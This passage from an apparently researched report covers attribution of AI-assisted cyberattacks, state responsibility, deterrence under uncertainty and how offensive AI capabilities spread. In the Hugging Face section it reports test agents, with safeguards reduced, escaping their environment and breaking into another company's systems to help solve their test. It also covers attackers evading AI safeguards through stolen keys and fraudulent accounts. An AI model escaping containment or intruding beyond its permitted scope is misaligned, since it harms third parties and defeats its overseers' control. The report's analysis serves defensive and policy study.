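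Malware analysts usually have a harder task, because they get a compiled program that has lost the source code's layout and most of its names. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2018), Caliskan and colleagues tried to identify programmers from compiled programs. Accuracy reached 96% with 100 candidate programmers and 83% with 600.

These results make the method look more accurate than it would be in a real investigation. Each contest entry had one author, and that author was always among the candidates. Malware often has several authors and includes borrowed code, and investigators may have no other sample of the culprit's work. Programmers can also disguise their style. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Quiring, Maier and Rieck automatically rewrote programs without changing what the programs did, and the accuracy of two attribution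 methods fell from over 88% to 1%.

Having a language model write the code also hides an attacker's own style, even if the attacker doesn't intend it. The style may instead reveal which model was used. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray and colleagues distinguished the code of five language models with about 95% accuracy. An investigator could use this to work out which AI company to ask for records, but a popular model has millions of users. The more an attacker edits the code by hand, the more of their own style may return.

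### What AI companies and victims can see

A company that hosts a model may have a record of what the attacker asked for, which investigators of older attacks rarely had. Anthropic learned that one of GTG-20006's operators spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz", and that a member of GTG-10007 was interviewing for a hacking job. An investigator with only the victims' computers would have had little chance of learning any of this.

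Attackers can make these records misleading. They use proxies, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts, according to SecurityBrief. The activist GTG-50029 switched between stolen keys to mix the requests with those of the keys' real owners.

AI companies also decide how much of their evidence to publish. Police can seek a court order for the rest, but a rival company or a foreign government generally has to trust the AI company's attribution. Outsiders can use the technical indicators Anthropic published for several of its 2026 cases to check the servers and malware, but not the conversations.

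Noisy agents leave the victim with plenty of evidence, but investigators can use thousands of recorded actions to reconstruct an intrusion in detail and still not know who was behind it. Google, for example, attributed the attack framework exploit_agent to Russian speakers based on Russian comments in the code, Otto reports. One comment marked where the user should enter API keys, so the author may have written the software for somebody else. Russian is also widely spoken outside Russia, and a model can write comments in any language on request. The comments make a Russian-speaking author more likely, but they are not evidence that the author worked for the Russian state.

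If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, the AI company's records disappear altogether.

| Evidence | Hosted model | Model on the attacker's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | AI company may have them | Only the attacker has them |
| Account, payment and login address | AI company has them, but they may be false or stolen | None |
| Traffic and malware in the victim's network | Victim can record them | Victim can record them |
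| Servers used in the attack | Hosting companies may have records | Hosting companies may have records |
| Ransom payments and use of stolen data | Investigators can look for them | Investigators can look for them |

An attacker who runs a model on private machines also can't hide among other users, since those machines hold a complete history of one group's work. But investigators may see that history only if the attacker is careless, as exploit_agent's operator was. They can ask an AI company for records of a hosted model's use before they know who the attacker is, but if the model is local, they have to find the attacker's machines first.

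### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Attackers also use models of this kind to stay hidden from AI companies.

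Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It assumed that somebody had meant to attack it, and thought the attacker might have bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model.

The agents were OpenAI's, and nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The agents escaped from the test environment, reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July to look for material that would help them solve the test.

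Fairly traditional evidence identified the agents. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, since an outsider could have hacked OpenAI and attacked from there. The three matches between the independent investigations, together with OpenAI's records of its own agents, made any other explanation unlikely.

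The usual reasoning about motive could easily have misled investigators. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It mapped what it could do and was fairly cautious. The same behaviour by a human intruder might have suggested a professional spy. Investigators of an AI-run attack now have to consider that it may have had no hostile operator, and to ask AI companies early whether any of their tests have gone wrong.

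Someone can still be responsible for an attack that has no hostile operator. OpenAI chose to run the test, reduced the safeguards and failed to contain the agents. CyberScoop has reported that California is suing the company over its agents' hacking that summer.

### When is a state legally responsible?

Technical attribution can identify the person behind an attack by name and address. To hold another state responsible under international law, a government also has to show that the person's actions count as that state's own. This would be simple for Olympic Destroyer if the US charges against military officers are right, because a state is responsible for what its officers do in their official role.

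State responsibility is harder to establish when the attackers are proxies. The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, adopted in 2001, make a state responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice had set a strict test for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and helped to choose their targets, but the court held that this did not make it responsible for their abuses unless it had effective control of the particular operations in which they occurred. In 1999 an appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal accepted a looser test, overall control, for organised armed groups. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt the looser test for state responsibility.

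Under the stricter test, if the allegations in the Yahoo case are true, Russia would be responsible for break-ins to the mailboxes that FSB officers told Karim Baratov to open, but probably not for Alexsey Belan's search for gift cards, which was for his own profit. Nor would it be responsible for Evil Corp's bank thefts, because protecting thieves is different from controlling their thefts. A state may still break a separate duty if it knowingly lets people harm other countries from its territory, but governments disagree about how far that duty applies to hacking.

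AI agents could make it harder to prove that a state controlled an attack. An official might give a contractor a broad aim, and the contractor's agents might choose the victims without either person knowing in advance. But agents need written instructions. Anthropic found that GTG-10007 saved its target lists and standing instructions between sessions. If investigators found a contractor's files and could match them to an agency's request, they would have better proof than a spoken order usually leaves.

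A separate question under the law of war is when a civilian who takes part in hacking loses protection from attack. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) apply the Red Cross's guidance, under which a civilian participates directly in hostilities if their act causes harm in one step or is an integral part of a specific joint operation. A volunteer who launches an attack by hand meets this test, as does one who approves each step an agent proposes. Saito and colleagues argue that a volunteer who gives agents a broad goal and walks away does not, because the agents make the later decisions. The guidance would then treat this volunteer like a weapons researcher, even though the harm might be greater.

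One objection is that the guidance already covers mines, which also cause harm after the person who laid them has left. Saito and colleagues reply that the person who lays a mine decides in advance what it will do. This reply is stronger for an agent told to "disrupt the enemy" than for one aimed at a named military network. Saito and colleagues propose measuring how much the person decided when launching the agent, and find that existing technical tools for governing AI do not record this.

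### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Governments attribute attacks partly so they can threaten to punish future ones. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky model a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of who is responsible. The defender wants to retaliate against only the guilty attacker.

"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" finds that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others can become more aggressive too, even without any contact between them. The defender suspects the first attacker more and the others less, so the others are less likely to face retaliation and attack more.

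Better attribution does not always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms does, and detecting more attacks generally does too. But if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute, the defender can become less sure whom to blame and less willing to retaliate. Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender retaliates only when it is at least 70% sure who attacked, and is 75% sure in each of 200 cases. It retaliates in all of them, punishing 150 guilty attackers and 50 innocent suspects. Further investigation then leaves it 95% sure in half the cases and 55% sure in the rest. It now retaliates in only 100 cases, punishing 95 guilty attackers and five innocent suspects. Fewer innocent suspects are punished, but 55 guilty attackers escape, so the threat of retaliation is weaker.

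The defender can do better by committing in advance to a retaliation policy, though not necessarily to retaliating more often after every signal. This commitment is hard to keep when it means acting against a state that may be innocent.

Under this model, criminals' use of AI could also embolden states. In the earlier example, the probability that a state was behind a sophisticated attack fell from 75% to 27% once criminals launched more of them. A government that retaliates only when a state is the more likely culprit would act at 75% but not at 27%, unless it had other evidence. States would then have less to fear from launching such attacks, even though their own methods had not changed. This is a theoretical prediction, and nobody has yet measured whether states are behaving this way.

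## What past transfers predict for AI capabilities

If criminals' use of AI makes states bolder, it matters how soon criminals get states' capabilities. Four earlier cases are dated well enough for a rough measurement. Each interval in the table runs from the release or first known use of a capability to its use by a different kind of attacker.

| Capability | First known use or release | Use by a different kind of attacker | Interval |
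|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | US National Security Agency; existed by 8 January 2017, leaked on 14 April | Adylkuzz criminals, between 24 April and 2 May 2017 | 10–18 days from the leak, at least 15 weeks from the exploit's existence |
| Coruna | Customer of a surveillance vendor, February 2025 | Thieves operating from China, by the end of 2025 | About 10 months |
| GTG-1002's method | Chinese state group, September 2025 | Lone activist, spring 2026 | 6–8 months |
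| ARTEX | Published 26 July 2026; Chinese state group from September | South Korean bank attacker, late September 2026 | About 9 weeks from release, at most 4 weeks from the state group's use |

It is unclear whether the bank attackers or the state group Storm-0940 used ARTEX first. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys dates the tool's release to 26 July, while Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) gives August. The FBI puts the first malicious use in August but doesn't name the attackers. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) reports that traces of ARTEX turned up in the bank attacks in late September. Storm-0940 was also breaking into organisations that month.

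The interval for GTG-1002 depends on how its method is defined. If the method is a framework that directs AI agents through an intrusion, the activist is the first user of a different kind whose use can be roughly dated, though some thieves may have used one earlier. If the method is any intrusion run largely by an AI agent, the extortionist GTG-2002 was using it in June 2025, before Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 spies.

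### What the intervals leave out

Investigators date a capability from when they first see it, which may be long after someone first used it. MITRE, for example, dates GTG-1002's campaign to September 2025, when Anthropic detected it. If investigators notice the first user late, the interval between the first and second users looks too short, and if they notice the second user late, it looks too long. State services hide better than criminal groups, so the first error is probably larger and the true intervals longer than they appear. The newest iPhone software that Coruna targeted dates from December 2023, so somebody had very likely used Coruna well before investigators first saw it in February 2025.

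The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because the table excludes tools that never spread, and nobody knows how many of those exist. Recent cases are also biased towards short intervals. A framework released in July 2026 could be in the table only if it had spread by early December, so ARTEX's nine weeks are a poor guide to how long the next framework will take to spread.

Researchers can also only count what companies find and publish. Anthropic's September report gave no overall figures for misuse (Martin, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, 2026). Much of what criminals use has moved out of public view. In the first half of 2026, the security company Flashpoint found criminals running their own models without safeguards (SiliconANGLE, *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use*, 2026).

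Observers can make the opposite mistake and see AI attacks where there were none. In the week of the FBI's first ARTEX warning, Microsoft 365 went down and US aviation authorities halted flights nationwide for hours. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence connected either event to ARTEX.

### The argument from precedent

Attack capabilities have repeatedly leaked or been sold by insiders and brokers. Cases like these support the argument that AI capabilities are similar and will therefore spread too, within months.

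The first premise is true of some capabilities, but the conclusion about months follows only if it is true of most of them soon after their first use, which the table can't show. Criminals were using EternalBlue within 18 days of the leak, but the National Security Agency had kept it to itself for an unknown time before the leak. The precedents are good evidence that a capability spreads quickly once it is public, but much weaker evidence of how long its owner can keep it from others.

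The second premise holds better for some AI capabilities than for others. ARTEX is a set of files that anyone can copy, so it spreads much as leaked exploits do. A method like GTG-1002's spreads by imitation or independent invention. The resemblance is weakest for a powerful model that runs on a company's own servers, because users never have a copy to pass on.

The company can also switch off such a model, whereas the National Security Agency had no similar way to recall EternalBlue. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. This also cut off businesses and governments in allied countries without warning, and some of them may have been using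 the models for defence.

Cost is another difference. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power. Few groups could build such a model, and even a stolen copy would need expensive servers. But attackers can rent a model or use somebody else's account, so these barriers protect less than they seem to.

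The precedents understate the risk from AI in two ways. No patch removes a model's general ability to find flaws, so an AI capability could eventually do more harm than a leaked exploit, even if it spreads slowly. AI developers also have commercial reasons to publish models that match last year's best. Before EternalBlue leaked, no company had a similar reason to publish an exploit like it, so the older cases are least informative about publication, which may be the fastest way for AI capabilities to spread.

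### A simple model of the wait

A small calculation shows how these routes combine. Suppose only one company has a certain AI capability. Each month there is a 2% chance that somebody leaks it, a 5% chance that somebody with access resells it, and a 15% chance that another developer publishes an open equivalent. Nobody has measured these chances, so the figures are only illustrative. If they stay constant and the routes are independent, the monthly rates add up, and the average wait before outsiders can get the capability is:

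1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 1 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 4.5 months

| Routes still open | Combined monthly rate | Average wait | Chance of spread within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22% | 4.5 months | 93% |
| Resale and open equivalent | 20% | 5 months | 91% |
| Leak and open equivalent | 17% | 6 months | 87% |
| Leak and resale | 7% | 14 months | 57% |
| Leak only | 2% | 50 months | 21% |

The value of closing one route depends heavily on which others are open. Stopping resale adds only a little over a month when an open equivalent is likely to be published, but about three years if nobody publishes one.

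The constant 15% monthly chance of an open equivalent is the least realistic assumption. A rival needs time to train a model, so an open equivalent is very unlikely in the first week and much more likely after six months. If one always arrived after 6.7 months, the average wait at a 15% monthly rate, the overall average would rise from 4.5 to 5.3 months. The routes also affect one another, since a leak gives resellers something to sell.

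### Having a tool and being able to use it

The calculation covers only the time until outsiders can get a capability, and they may then be unable to use it well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and new ways of fighting, so few navies adopted them. Suicide bombing was cheap, but some long-established militant groups never took it up because it did not fit how they already worked.

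Max Smeets applied similar reasoning to hacking in *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book about why most states struggle to build a military cyber force. Smeets lists five requirements: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisational structure. People matter most, and they include analysts, linguists and lawyers as well as hackers. On this view, a state that buys an exploit has met only one requirement.

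Crime depends on skilled people too. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that vulnerable companies far outnumbered the people trained to attack them, partly because legal software jobs pay well. Many companies could therefore neglect security without much risk. Murphy and Stone expect AI to replace enough human labour to make attacks on these companies worthwhile.

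Sources disagree on whether agents already supply the missing skill. The FBI warns, in an alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. In January and February 2026, Amazon watched an attacker with limited skills use several commercial AI tools to break into FortiGate firewalls, but the attacker got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, not a flaw in the product. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* concludes that AI makes attacks more efficient at scale but does not replace technical skill.

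The FortiGate case supports both views. The attacker could not have run the campaign without AI, but AI supplied only enough skill to enter poorly protected systems. The activist GTG-50029, who exploited a new WordPress flaw and built custom software, is better evidence that agents can supply more skill, though nobody knows what this person could have done without AI.

The known users of ARTEX fit Smeets's argument fairly well. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used it to speed up work they were already doing. Greig's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that most are state groups from China and North Korea. One is Salt Typhoon, which was already skilled at hacking; US agencies blame it for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. But Microsoft recognises established groups more easily than newcomers, so its list probably overstates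 how much experienced attackers dominate.

Agents now provide some of Smeets's five requirements: tools, exploits for many known flaws and much of an operator's labour. Attackers can rent or steal the infrastructure. Agents help less with organisation, because somebody still has to decide which secrets matter, keep an operation hidden for a year or turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash.

Horowitz's theory suggests that small, new groups will let AI agents work freely sooner than large services, because they have fewer rules and habits to change. The 2026 cases offer some support for this, since the activist and the thieves supervised their agents less than the Russian spies did. Skill therefore still limits who can run a long, secret operation, but it limits ordinary break-ins much less than it used to.

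### Forecasts and what happened in 2026

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an assessment of AI's effect on hacking up to 2027. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) summarises several of its judgments. The NCSC thought AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and more frequent, and would shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. It expected only highly capable attackers to make full use of the most advanced AI in the near term, and many others to adapt commercial and open models.

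The forecast about speed has held up well. The attacks on PaperCut in August 2026, which were probably AI-assisted, began within days of the flaws' disclosure. The forecast about frequency is harder to check, since neither the FBI nor CISA has published a count of AI-run attacks. Both forecasts were fairly safe, because any increase, however small, would have made them correct.

The NCSC's forecast about highly capable attackers now looks too cautious. Google caught criminals with an AI-developed zero-day in May 2026, and the activist also found a new flaw. But neither feat was as difficult as taking over an iPhone, so the forecast was not entirely wrong.

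The NCSC also judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. Google's exploit_agent case of November 2026 is a debatable example, because the framework exploited flaws that vendors had already fixed and a person had set it up. The forecast has held so far, but only if "advanced" is defined strictly.

Koch's own forecast for 2026 to 2028 is easier to check because it has dates. Koch expected that in 18 to 36 months, criminal services would package AI-run attacks and capable attackers would use AI to develop exploits. Google had found the AI-developed zero-day by May 2026, and by November the FBI was warning about a commercial version of ARTEX. Both came at least six months earlier than Koch expected. Koch was right, though, that most criminals would use packaged capabilities instead of becoming experts.

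Test results have gone out of date just as quickly. In March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model had completed a simulated attack on a company from start to finish. By July the strongest closed models were completing a different simulated attack in most attempts. The tests may have differed in difficulty, but anyone who planned around the March result would soon have been wrong.

### Deception, intrusion and zero-days

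Deception has already spread to both criminals and states, which can buy the software for it, so the remaining questions are about scale. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The FBI thinks the true figures may be higher. AI-assisted fraud made up $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, or about 7%.

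A rise in next year's figures would be only a rough sign of more AI fraud, since victims may also be getting better at recognising it. Customer records from a shared supplier would be better evidence of who uses AI for deception. In June 2026 the FBI, Google and the telecommunications company Lumen disrupted Outsider Enterprise, a service that reportedly used AI to make phishing websites. ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* (2026) reports that the service may be linked to the theft of more than 3.8 million card records. A customer list, if the service kept one, could show whether state hackers were paying for the same tools as thieves.

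AI-run intrusion is spreading now, and two figures can serve as baselines for later results. Of the users Anthropic banned, 6.5% had AI move through a victim's network, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an attack in one of ten attempts. A large rise in either figure would mean that more attackers could run these intrusions, with less chance for an AI company to stop them. It would matter more to spies if agents became harder to detect. The NCSC found in March that models' attacks were still fairly easy to detect, which makes them a poor choice for an operation meant to last a year.

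The ability to find difficult zero-days has spread least. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Kimi K3, by contrast, never managed to run its own code in the browser test. The clearest early warning would be an open-weight model that succeeds in that test.

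Another sign would be thieves using a new phone exploit they had evidently developed themselves. Coruna would not qualify, because the thieves seem to have added only the program that searched for cryptocurrency. Exploit prices are a more ambiguous sign, since they could fall because AI makes exploits easier to find, or rise because defenders use the same models to fix flaws and leave fewer to sell.

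### Which measures close which routes

Restricted release delays the spread of a hosted model's capabilities. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos to selected defenders instead of making it generally available. This is meant to let software makers use the model to find flaws, then write and distribute patches before attackers have anything comparable. In the simple model above, they would have about four and a half months to do this.

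That may be long enough for a software maker to fix its products, but many of its customers will take longer to install the fixes. In a 2025 UK government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Each new patch also gives attackers with tools like exploit_agent a starting point for an attack. Giving defenders a head start could therefore make well-run companies safer while exposing slow ones to more published flaws. Restricted release would work better if the same defenders also helped slow organisations install the patches.

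Account checks make it harder for attackers to buy access under a false name. They don't stop someone with a stolen access key, and determined users can still get past them on a large scale. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to train models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

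If Anthropic is right, each account averaged roughly 43,000 exchanges in three months, which is a lot for an ordinary customer. Volume limits might have caught this sooner than identity checks. Stopping such training could matter more than blocking individual hackers because it might delay an open equivalent, the route with the largest effect in the calculation. Nobody knows how long that delay would be.

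Takedowns work best against tools that depend on their operator. Outsider Enterprise was a service, so disrupting it could affect all its customers. A takedown would be less effective against ARTEX because its users had their own copies. IntelFusions reports that the code had more than 12,000 copies on GitHub by the time the developer withdrew it. According to The Hacker News, the English translation was being copied about every two minutes on 20 November.

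ARTEX became somewhat riskier to use after its withdrawal, because there was no longer an official version to trust. YAC News reports that somebody hid a backdoor in a packaged copy that people downloaded about 9,000 times. But only 62 internet-facing installations were running that copy in early November. A careful spy service could inspect the code first, so the risk probably discourages amateurs more than professionals.

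Action against brokers, such as the US sanctions on Operation Zero and the voluntary Pall Mall Process, closes the resale route. For an AI framework, stopping resale achieves little if anyone can download an equivalent. It could achieve much more for iPhone exploits, because hardly anyone gives away a working zero-day. If the monthly chance of an open equivalent were 1% instead of 15%, and the other chances stayed the same, the average wait would be 12.5 months, and stopping resale would extend it to about 33. That benefit would shrink once open-weight models could write such exploits.
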